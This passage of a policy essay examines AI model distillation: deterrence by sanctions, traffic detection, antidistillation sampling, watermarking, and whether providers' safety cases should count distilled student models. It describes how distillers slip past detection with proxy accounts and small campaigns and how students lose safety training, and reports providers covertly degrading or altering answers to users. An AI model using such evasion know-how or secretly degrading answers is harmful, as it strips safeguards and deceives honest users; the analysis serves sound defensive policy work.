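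It is also uncertain how well an Entity List penalty would deter distillation. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, citing its work on AI for the Chinese military. Anthropic later accused the company of distilling Claude in June and July 2026. This case isn't a fair test of the threat the House bill would create, because Zhipu wasn't listed for distillation and nobody had promised to remove it if it refrained. The case does show that being on the list doesn't stop a company from getting access to Claude.

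Heavier sanctions would also cause problems in the United States. Just Security warns that cloud companies would have to screen more customers, and that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American companies whose products use Chinese open-weight models. Those companies may have done nothing wrong in choosing a cheap model with a permissive licence.

### The case against punishing distillation

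Fedasiuk argues that the United States should punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself. The technique is standard across the industry, and a general ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn saved answers into training data. If a ban did work, it would protect two or three leading companies and hurt everyone else who wants to build on their progress. According to Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026), even the three US security agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" in their September advisory.

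Some Chinese critics doubt that fraud is the real concern. A critique from Fudan University describes the American measures as a new round of technology controls introduced in the name of distillation, and attributes them to unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

Another objection is that closed developers built their own models on text whose authors never gave permission. They can answer that a distiller agreed to a contract, while most people who wrote books and web pages had no contract with an AI company. This difference is real but not always clear. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had broken Reddit's user agreement by taking people's posts to train Claude. Anthropic disputed this. The answer also limits what closed developers can demand, because if the wrong lies in breaking an agreement, people who use the student model without having agreed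 to the terms have done nothing wrong.

Fedasiuk's proposal to focus on fraud is probably the fairest legal rule, and it is easier to defend than a ban on a common research method. It would do less for safety, because a student model trained through one honest account is no safer than one trained through thousands of fake accounts. Even if the charge of hypocrisy is right and a provider has no moral standing to complain, the student still lacks the provider's safeguards.

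### What a ban contributes as evidence of safety

Safety engineers rank protections by how much they depend on people behaving well. The usual ranking, called the hierarchy of controls, puts removing the hazard first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then physical barriers, then rules and training, and finally protective equipment. A guard that stops a saw when a hand gets too close will protect even a tired or careless worker, while a warning sign may not.

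Removing the hazard from a closed model would mean offering it without the dangerous ability. Withholding reasoning traces is a kind of barrier, although distillers have found ways around it. Terms of service are like a warning sign, and are arguably weaker than most workplace rules, because a worker usually wants to avoid injury, while a distiller can profit from breaking the terms and leave other people to bear most of the risk.

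A ban can still deter a distiller if the expected penalty is large enough. Let V be the value of the answers to the distiller, C the cost of collecting them, p the chance of a penalty and F its size. A company that cares only about money will hold back when

p × F > V − C.

Suppose a company pays $2 million in fees to collect answers worth $20 million, and there is a 10% chance that the provider identifies the company and makes it pay a penalty. To make this unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to exceed ($20 million − $2 million) / 0.1 = $180 million. Under Anthropic's usual limit on damages, it would be at most $2 million. Losing access would also hurt the company, but not much if a proxy service can quickly supply new accounts.

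Detection alone doesn't seem to be enough to stop distillation. Anthropic's counts of distillation by DeepSeek and Moonshot rose sharply after it publicly named them in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and nobody knows how much they would have distilled without the accusations, but neither company seems to have been deterred.

Closer cooperation between providers might increase p by raising the chance of identifying a distiller, but this would do little if F remained small. Just Security reports that some developers withhold information about attackers because they are unsure what antitrust law allows them to share, and recommends that US regulators issue guidance.

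Terms of service probably have more influence on businesses with assets in the United States, lawyers and a reputation to protect. Anthropic's terms also let it suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the ban, and require customers to help it verify their identity and use of the service. The number of projects that companies have abandoned because of such terms is unknown, since companies rarely announce that they decided not to train a model. OpenAI's terms did not deter the Alpaca and Vicuna teams, who knew about them and trained their models anyway.

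A ban has to deter developers before they release the student. A court might order a website to remove an open-weight model, but it couldn't recover every copy already downloaded. A fine paid years later wouldn't disable those copies or add safeguards to them. Other developers can also train new models on the student's answers. Just Security cites an analysis of the Chinese AI industry which found that abilities extracted by a few labs were already spreading to others through open releases and published techniques, and that sanctions on individual companies can't easily stop this.

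## Can a provider detect distillation or make its outputs useless for it?

A contract can't stop anyone from training on saved answers, so providers also use technical defences. They can check who opens an account, look for signs of distillation in their traffic, alter answers so that a student model learns less from them, or mark answers so that a student trained on them carries a trace. These defences usually burden honest customers too.

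### Identity checks and shared intelligence

Identity checks make fake accounts harder to open. After the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people had most often exploited. The checks are probably also harder for students and two-person start-ups to pass than for large companies. They don't stop people from getting a model's answers second-hand, as SenseTime allegedly did from data vendors.

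A distiller who uses several companies' models may look ordinary to each of them. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that resell API access. ASIS International reports that the White House also plans to help companies coordinate. But when companies share this information, customers could lose access to several services because of one provider's mistake.

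### Looking for patterns in traffic

A single prompt rarely reveals that someone is distilling. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for this repetition and narrow focus, and for prompts meant to draw out the model's reasoning.

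Account behaviour provides other clues. The advisory suggests comparing each account's usage with its type of subscription, and watching for new accounts that immediately hit their limits. CyberInsider, summarising the advisory, also lists round-the-clock automated activity and accounts shared across many network addresses.

Plenty of honest customers fit parts of this description. A company that uses Claude to sort support tickets sends near-identical requests day and night, and a researcher running a benchmark sends thousands of narrow questions in one burst. Looking at accounts one by one doesn't help much either, because the accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged only about 670 exchanges each, and a programmer with a coding agent could easily exceed that.

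In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) conclude from the public reports that providers probably recognise most campaigns only in hindsight. They consider real-time detection across groups of related requests an important but difficult goal. Anthropic did, however, catch MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

### A thousand examples among millions

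The campaigns providers have reported are large. The Google case that Lawfare mentions involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. That is small compared with what Anthropic reported, but it is 100 times the size of the s1 team's final training set.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest customers send a provider about 1 million maths questions a week, and that the weekly total has a standard deviation of 20,000. A campaign that adds 1 million questions in a week raises the total by

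1,000,000 / 20,000 = 50 standard deviations,

which nobody could miss. A thousand extra questions raise it by 0.05 standard deviations, far less than the ordinary difference between one week and the next. The s1 team actually collected about 59,000 traces before choosing its thousand. In one week, that would be about three standard deviations, enough to notice but also the sort of rise that the start of a university term might cause.

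A provider could lower its threshold, but it would then flag many more honest customers. It could also look at content instead of volume, as its misuse classifiers already do for openly dangerous subjects. But those classifiers can miss small sets of harmless-looking questions, including ordinary chemistry questions like those in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment. Catching campaigns of millions of exchanges is therefore no evidence that a provider would notice a thousand well-chosen ones.

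### Secretly giving suspects worse answers

A provider can ban an account it suspects of distillation, but the ban alerts the distiller, who may switch to another account. The US agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, a less visible way to reduce what they gain. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, calls this the advisory's most striking recommendation because providers would do it without telling the user. According to CyberInsider, the options include reducing the model's reasoning depth and sending requests to a less capable model, and the agencies reserve both for cases where the provider is highly confident that the user is distilling.

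It is unclear how much this would achieve, since Guha and colleagues' student models learned more from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one, and the s1 team's student model learned a lot from traces even though many of them had wrong answers.

The harm to wrongly flagged customers is easier to estimate. Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else:

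- distillers flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- honest customers flagged: 0.005 × 999,000 ≈ 5,000

About 84% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers, even though the detector is right about almost everyone. If it wrongly flagged only one honest customer in 10,000, about 100 honest customers would still get worse answers.

Those customers would get a worse product than they paid for. They might deploy faulty code or rely on a poor answer about a medicine, and they couldn't appeal a decision they didn't know about. Distillers are better placed to notice because the companies accused in the advisory check the quality of the answers they collect, according to that document. Secret degradation could therefore harm honest customers more than distillers. It could also reach people who never chose to use the provider's model, such as the Kimi customers whose requests Moonshot allegedly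 forwarded to Claude.

Providers have already tried some concealment. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) cites leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of fake tools to the instructions in some sessions. Libon and colleagues class this as a defence against distillation. Anthropic had also planned to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers, until people objected.

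Openly refusing or suspending a suspect seems fairer, because a wrongly flagged customer can then complain or go elsewhere. It also tells distillers that the provider has noticed them, but a provider that values its customers' trust should probably accept that drawback, especially when the benefit of secrecy is so uncertain.

### Antidistillation sampling

Another approach alters everyone's answers, so the provider doesn't have to identify the distiller. A model often has several reasonable next words to choose from, and the method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) favours the ones that would make the worst training data.

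1. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it chooses a stand-in, called the proxy model.
2. It measures the proxy's loss on a set of problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. It then calculates the gradient g, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights would raise that loss fastest.
3. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a tiny distance ε in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at the problems.
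4. For each token the teacher is about to write, both copies assign a probability to every candidate. Each candidate gets a score:

   Δ = (log probability from the worse copy − log probability from the original) / ε

5. The provider samples the token from the teacher's probabilities, adjusted by the scores:

   adjusted probability ∝ exp(log p / τ + λΔ)

Here p is the teacher's own probability for the token, the temperature τ sets how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

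A positive score means that the worse copy assigns the token a higher probability than the original does. To a close approximation, it also means that training the proxy on that token would raise the proxy's loss, because both effects depend on the dot product of g with the gradient of the token's log probability. The provider can therefore score the whole vocabulary by running the proxy twice per output token, without a separate training step for every candidate.

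Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with τ = 1, and that λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The new weights are 0.6 × e^−0.5 ≈ 0.36 and 0.4 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.66, which normalize to probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.64. The teacher now usually writes the second word, which was already plausible. A word that started with a probability of one in a million would stay very unlikely unless λ were large.

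Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on maths problems. The teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, and the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so the effect carried over to a different model family. They compared the method with raising the temperature, which also makes text worse as training data. With a higher temperature, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did worse than it had without distillation, compared with 70% under antidistillation sampling.

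These accuracy figures count only the final answer, and the reasoning before it can include irrelevant words or gibberish. At a setting where the teacher scored 82.0%, its reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet was clear, apart from a stray "beverage" and a reference to "Stingy Betty" near the end. At 70.8%, a solution about a painter's sales began with unrelated words such as "fiber" and "drinks" and a statement that the model wasn't designed to help with sales calculations, but it still reached the correct total of $1,200. At 28.4%, much of the text was gibberish in several languages.

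This matters more for a closed provider than the experiment suggests, because closed providers already hide the raw reasoning and would have to alter the text that customers read.

### Later tests of altered outputs

Researchers have since tried to reduce the damage to the teacher's text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that any test of such a defence must measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable, as well as whether the answer is right. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each trace, which keeps the rest coherent and makes the defence harder to notice.

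*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* proposes rewriting the teacher's reasoning after it is complete. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the rewriting improved the teacher's accuracy by up to 34.7%, while antidistillation sampling and another earlier method lowered it. The accuracy of students trained on the rewritten traces fell to about 10%, close to random guessing. If that result held up against capable distillers, it would remove the main objection to altering outputs.

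Tests of antidistillation sampling give reason to doubt the defence. With it set to moderate strength, the teacher lost about 20% of its accuracy and the student about 40%, but Libon and colleagues found that the student's loss depended heavily on the assumed distiller. When they varied how many queries the distiller could make and which features the API offered, the student lost only a few per cent under some assumptions. They warn that a defence tested against a weak opponent can give regulators and companies false assurance, and may be worse than none if it discourages the search for something better.

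Javaheri and colleagues make a related criticism. They found no earlier study that had measured a defence's effect after the student received further training, although commercial developers normally continue training after distillation. They tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling:

| Strength | Teacher's relative loss | Student's loss after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost none |
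| Mild | 30% | Almost none |
| High | 86% | Still substantial |

At the highest strength, the student did badly mainly because its teacher had become very bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept. They similarly found that the summaries closed providers show instead of raw reasoning gave little protection once the student had received further training. The experiments covered only maths and used small models (the students that received both kinds of training had at most 3 billion parameters), so larger students might respond differently.

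A more basic problem is that a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps that would teach a student model to write proofs, so removing them harms both uses. Javaheri and colleagues think defences make more sense when they cover one dangerous field, where a provider may reasonably accept some lost usefulness for extra safety. Their example is Fable 5's safeguards on hacking, which reportedly frustrated Zhipu.

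### Watermarks that leave a trace in the student

A watermark adds a statistical pattern to text while leaving it useful. In a common design, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a "green list", say a quarter of the vocabulary, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader sees nothing odd. Someone with the key can count how often the text uses green tokens.

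Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student can pick up a faint trace of the watermark. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to write 100,000 instructions and answers, with and without a watermark, and trained another Llama model on different mixtures of the two. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark even when only 5% of the training text carried it. An unrelated model would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing such a strong result. They ran watermarked text through the student and examined which tokens it favoured next, counting each combination of tokens only once so that repetition couldn't cause a false alarm.

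Newer methods are designed to leave a stronger trace with less loss of quality. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to make the student easier to identify instead of weaker. An ordinary green-list watermark boosts every green token equally. This method boosts each green token in proportion to q(1 − L), where q is a proxy model's probability for that token and L is the total probability of all the green tokens. If L is 0.5, q(1 − L) is 0.2 for a token with q = 0.4 and only 0.0005 for one with q = 0.001. The largest boosts therefore go to tokens that a student is likely to absorb.

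A mark can even pass to a student that never sees the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to hide a mark in the scores a model gives when it grades a student's attempts. The student's answers and solution strategies acquired a pattern that was still detectable after more training. This could help detect cases such as DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader.

### Testing a suspected student

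Xu and colleagues give a simple test for a suspected student. The provider takes n different pieces of text and measures the average probability g that the student gives to green tokens next. If the student has no connection with the key, g should be close to γ, the green share of the vocabulary. When g is higher, a cautious upper limit on the probability of getting such a result by chance, the p-value, is

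p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the student gives green tokens an average probability of 27%. With 10,000 pieces of text,

p = exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. With only 1,000 pieces, the same 2-point difference gives p ≈ 0.45, which is no evidence at all. With 100,000, chance is practically impossible. If the student's weights are open, the provider can run as many texts as it likes.

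In Xu and colleagues' tests on school maths, the average p-value was 0.09 for the ordinary watermark and 0.01 for their own method at the same teacher accuracy. A provider that tests many models needs a strict threshold, because up to 9 of every 100 unrelated models could look suspicious at p = 0.09, compared with one at p = 0.01.

A tiny p-value shows that watermarked text influenced the student, but not who collected the text or whether they broke a contract, because the student's developer might have found it on web pages or in a public dataset. Records of what the provider sent to suspected accounts would help. In one of Sander and colleagues' tests, the p-value was about one in a million when the student had trained on 0.1% of the recorded text, and below 10⁻³⁰ at 10%.

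The first widely used watermarks may not be well suited to detecting distillation. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announces one for future Claude models, with older models to follow, as a way to comply with the EU AI Act. It makes choices using the key and the preceding words instead of a random number, so it barely affects quality. When Google DeepMind tried the original version of this watermark on some Gemini traffic, users' ratings showed no significant difference. But *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models need many examples to learn such low-distortion watermarks, and that later training on normal text can make a learned watermark fade.

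Claude's watermark is also sparser in code, where often only one token will work, and many of the alleged campaigns targeted coding skill. The watermark doesn't identify the customer, which protects privacy but means the mark alone can't show which account supplied the text.

Even a perfect test provides evidence only after someone has trained the student. It might support a lawsuit or sanctions, but it doesn't make the student less capable. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, students trained entirely on watermarked text averaged 15.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 15.8% for those trained on text without a watermark.

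## Must a provider's safety argument count distillation that it forbids?

Contracts, monitoring and altered outputs can reduce forbidden distillation, but none of them reliably stops it. A provider that offers a capable closed model can therefore expect somebody to train open models on its answers. Its safety argument could count all the harm those models might do, none of it, or only the part that wouldn't have happened without the closed model's release.

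### Foreseeable misuse

The argument for counting the harm has four premises:

1. Forbidden distillation is foreseeable, and providers have already observed it.
2. Offering the model contributes to it, because distillers need the model's answers.
3. The resulting students can help people do things that the provider's safeguards would have blocked.
4. A safety case that leaves out a known route to harm overstates its conclusion.

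Product safety engineers reason in much the same way. People stand on chairs despite warning labels, so a furniture maker still has to check what happens when they do. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider specifies, so a use that the provider forbids still falls under the definition if it is reasonably foreseeable.

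Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks from such misuse as well as from normal use. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects this duty to the principles of precaution and proportionality, which suggests that a provider should work harder on likely and serious misuse than on remote possibilities.

The Act doesn't settle the question for models such as Claude, though. Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and only to risks that can reasonably be reduced or eliminated. The most capable general-purpose models have separate duties concerning "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by foreseeable effects that can spread "across the value chain". A provider could argue that this phrase refers to businesses that build on its model with permission,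 but not to a student model distilled without permission. The definition also covers only risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a student might fall well short of that level.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to meet those duties, gives more support for counting distillation. Its examples of monitoring after release include collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions and any resulting incidents. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification for releasing the model. The appearance of a capable student model with weak refusals could well be one. Neither passage mentions distillation, so a developer could read both more narrowly.

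We can be more confident that a release contributes to distillation than about how much it contributes. A distiller who can't query Claude may query GPT or Gemini, and a student model can learn the same skill from public code or through its own reinforcement learning. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured the effect only for harmful chemistry. But uncertainty about the size of a risk is a reason to give a wide estimate, not to leave the risk out. In its February report, Anthropic sensibly considered the possibility of stolen weights, judged it unlikely and gave its reasons.

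Research on risk assessment supports the premise about omitted routes. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modelling as mapping the causal pathways from hazard to harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticise current methods for relying on selective testing and often making no serious attempt to assess all pathways, direct and indirect. Distillation is an indirect pathway, and selective tests of a provider's own service would easily miss it.

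No safety case can cover everything, and a developer may legitimately limit its scope, as Clymer and colleagues did when they confined their example to an API, but the conclusion then needs the same limit. Good evidence that customers are unlikely to build a weapon with the service's help may not show that releasing the model adds very little risk to the world. To make the broader claim, a developer has to estimate how much risk student models add, or at least explain why it expects that risk to be small.

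### Consistency with public warnings

Some closed developers have publicly called distilled copies dangerous, which gives them a further reason to count those copies. The Frontier Model Forum warns that students distilled for coding could increase cybersecurity risk, because they pick up little or none of their teachers' safety training. Anthropic warned of significant national security risks from distilled models in the same month it published its first risk report, which gave no estimate of those risks. A company that believes copies of its model are dangerous enough to need a government response has reason to include them in its own risk assessment. If it has evidence that the copies add little risk, it should share that evidence with the officials it is asking to act.

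This argument shows that the two statements are hard to reconcile, but it can't show which one is wrong. The risk report may understate the danger, or the public warning may exaggerate a danger that is also a commercial threat. Critics who dismiss the warnings as lobbying can't also use them as proof that the distilled models are dangerous, but they can fairly ask the company which statement it stands by.

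The statements may also concern different harms. In late July 2026 Anthropic published a statement about open-weight models by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. His main concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger, and suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second concern is the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A warning about Chinese military power doesn't contradict a low rating for the risk that individuals will use Claude to make a known weapon.

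That explains only part of the mismatch, because Anthropic has also warned that distilled systems may lack safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development, and it rates the threat of weapons development in its risk reports. The definition and experiments in its August report narrowed the gap between its warnings and its risk assessment, but Anthropic still hasn't said how much distillation adds to any rating.

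### When someone else breaks the rules

A provider could agree that distillation is foreseeable and still deny that the student belongs in its safety argument. Another company chose to break the terms, trained the student, decided how much safety training to give it and released the weights. The provider took no part in those decisions, and it can't inspect the training or withdraw the model. If it must still count the harm the student does, everyone who wrote a chemistry textbook or research paper in the student's training data would seem to have the same duty.

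The law often assigns responsibility to whoever makes the later choice. According to CEE Legal Matters, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. CEE Legal Matters gives the example of a company where someone uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs although Microsoft has forbidden it. By analogy, Moonshot would be responsible for Kimi, whatever Kimi learned from Claude.

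One person's wrongdoing doesn't always remove the responsibility of another whose earlier conduct made it possible. In the English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), boys from a youth detention centre damaged a yacht after slipping away while the officers in charge were asleep. The House of Lords ruled that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the boys had chosen to cause the damage, because that kind of damage was a likely result of leaving them unsupervised.

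A safety case is meant to estimate what will happen if the developer releases the model, so it doesn't need to settle who is to blame. The EU AI Act likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, without mentioning fault. A hospital can buy a backup generator without accepting blame for power cuts. Similarly, Anthropic could hold Moonshot entirely responsible for a student model and still include that model in its estimate.

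Safety arguments about misuse already count acts that the provider forbids. They cover jailbreaking, which breaks the usage policy, and possible theft of the weights, which is a more serious offence than breaking a contract. If they could leave out every route to harm that depends on someone else's wrongdoing, they would have very little left to cover.

If a safety argument could leave out forbidden distillation, a provider could make its model look safer by adding a sentence to its terms of service. Suppose two providers offer equally capable models with identical safeguards, and somebody trains an equally dangerous student on each model's outputs. If only one provider forbids distillation, that provider would have the better safety argument, although both students pose the same danger to the public. A ban should lower the estimated risk only to the extent that it deters people from distilling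 the model.

A provider can't inspect a student model that doesn't exist yet, but anyone can download an open-weight student after its release. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 soon after its launch. A provider can also train its own students, as Anthropic did for its August report. Buhl and colleagues note that developers have more and earlier information about their systems than outsiders do, which is one reason to put the burden of a safety case on them. With distillation, that information includes logs of the answers a suspected distiller collected.

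Some developers already assume that they can judge other companies' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor lacks comparable safeguards before relaxing its own. A company that can assess a competitor's model well enough to lower its own protections can also assess a student model well enough to count it in a safety argument, even if the company can't tell exactly how much the student learned from its model's answers.

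The comparison with textbooks is stronger. Almost everything a dangerous model knows came from somebody, so contributing to its knowledge can't be enough to make a source significant. But a chemistry textbook's estimated contribution to the risk would usually be close to zero, because hundreds of other books contain the same chemistry and withdrawing one would hardly affect anyone's chance of making a weapon. Scientists do consider possible misuse before publishing work that would make a real difference, such as a method for making a virus more transmissible.

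The comparison therefore supports measuring how much a source adds, but it is a poor reason to ignore sources that add a lot. A provider can't follow every model trained on a student, or on that student's students. The comparison suggests that it can stop where its contribution becomes too small or too uncertain to estimate, and explain in its safety argument why it stopped there.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

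An estimate of marginal risk includes only how much sooner a dangerous open model appears, or how much more capable it is, because of a release. A textbook that changes neither adds no marginal risk. Suppose, with invented dates, that a release causes an open model able to give serious help with cyberattacks to appear in June, when an equally capable one would otherwise have appeared in December. The provider then counts six months of extra danger and nothing after December.

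The Frontier Model Forum similarly considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model creates heightened marginal risk and is not "merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

To calculate the difference, the provider has to choose a baseline for its release. Williams and colleagues list four options: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. This choice could decide the result for distillation, because a model distilled from Claude might look very dangerous compared with the technology of 2023 but ordinary compared with open models trained on GPT and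 Gemini outputs.

Each provider can also point to the others. Suppose three closed models are available, and each gives distillers an independent 50% chance of producing an open model with a certain dangerous skill. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

Suppose three closed models each give distillers an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. With only two of the models available, it would be 1 − 0.5² = 75%, so each provider can truthfully report that its own model adds 12.5 percentage points. These three contributions total 37.5 points, and no provider accounts for the other 50. The problem gets worse as distillation gets easier. If each model gave distillers a 90% chance, the total would be 99.9%, and each provider would report adding only 0.9 points.

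Meta's 2025 framework had this problem in an extreme form. As Williams and colleagues describe it, a model met the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If either of two models would be enough, neither would meet the threshold. They compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable.

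A competitor's model may also be a poor substitute for the provider's own. Williams and colleagues point out that bad actors might not know which model is riskiest, might find it hard to switch, or might achieve more with two models than with either alone. Distillers can combine teachers, as Zhipu allegedly did for hacking, so losing one might set them back more than the difference in the teachers' test scores would suggest.

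Including models that competitors haven't released yet makes the baseline even less reliable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It also recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Similarly, a release that raises a high risk by a small percentage may do more harm than one that doubles a tiny risk.

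*Marginal Risk is BS*, a blog post, objects to the whole approach. It imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% monthly chance of causing a pandemic, and argues that this wouldn't become acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. The post also argues that companies can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% in a month would together add 10%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected because the baseline keeps shifting.

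According to a footnote in the post, simple addition can overstate the total risk because two failures may overlap, with either one enough to cause the disaster. This correction is fair, but it doesn't justify a baseline made up of competitors' models, because overlapping risks are the ones for which each company reports the smallest contribution.

The EU code uses a baseline of this kind for security. It exempts a closed model from its security commitment if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This is mostly sensible, since a thief would gain little from stealing the closed model. However, if an open student overtook its older teacher, the code would no longer require the developer to protect the teacher, even if the student had learned much of its ability from that model. The exemption may be reasonable once the student exists, but it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility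 of distillation beforehand.

Measuring the risk a release adds is still better than attributing to the provider everything a student model can do, because the student would have learned much of it anyway. The baseline should be a world in which the provider had not offered its model, so that it excludes students distilled from that model. The provider should also report the total risk alongside its own share, because each provider's share can be small even when the total is large.

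### Why Anthropic looks at total risk

Anthropic's scaling policy starts from the premise that catastrophic risk depends on many developers, so "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says this is why it separates its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

The same reasoning supports counting student models. If the total is what matters, a release that makes other developers' models more dangerous adds to it, even when the released model is well protected. Although Anthropic can't control what other developers do, it controls some of what they can learn from Claude.

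Distillation could also weaken Anthropic's promises to delay its own work on "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic commits to delaying development or deployment if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. If a competitor with a distilled model were close behind and had weak safeguards, neither commitment would apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to. A successful copy of Claude might therefore increase risk even if nobody misused it, by reducing the pressure on Anthropic to slow down.

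### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Amodei's July statement responded to an open letter in support of open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind the letter. The letter appeared on 24 July, during a debate about how the US government should respond to Moonshot's alleged distillation (MLex, *US technology companies defend open-source AI models*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed it although they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories.

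Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. Its signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, but ask policymakers to address them through targeted legal and commercial frameworks instead of sweeping restrictions. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models.

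Amodei agreed with much of this, including the call for targeted measures against distillation, and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei instead supported export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

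The disagreement was about safety. Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Amodei wanted tests for such risks before release.

Neither document discusses what a closed developer should write in its own risk assessment. The signatories mainly describe forbidden distillation as a loss of value, so the consistency argument applies less to a company whose only public statement on the subject is the letter. A company can also support legal action against distillers and still count the distillation that continues despite it.

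Amodei's statement includes a rough judgement of distillation's marginal effect. He argues that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow, and can bring them "within a few months" of the American frontier. He doesn't estimate how far behind they would be without it, which one would also need to know to work out how much sooner dangerous abilities become available. Anthropic could still use his judgement as a starting point for including the effect in its own reports.

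Testing every capable model before release would put the main burden on the student's developer, which knows most about how it trained the student. That seems fair, and it would give the teacher's provider good evidence about the student. But Amodei acknowledges that such testing would have to be global and include even the Chinese Communist Party. Until then, a closed developer can't assume that somebody will catch a dangerous student before it reaches the public.

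### What follows for staged and restricted release

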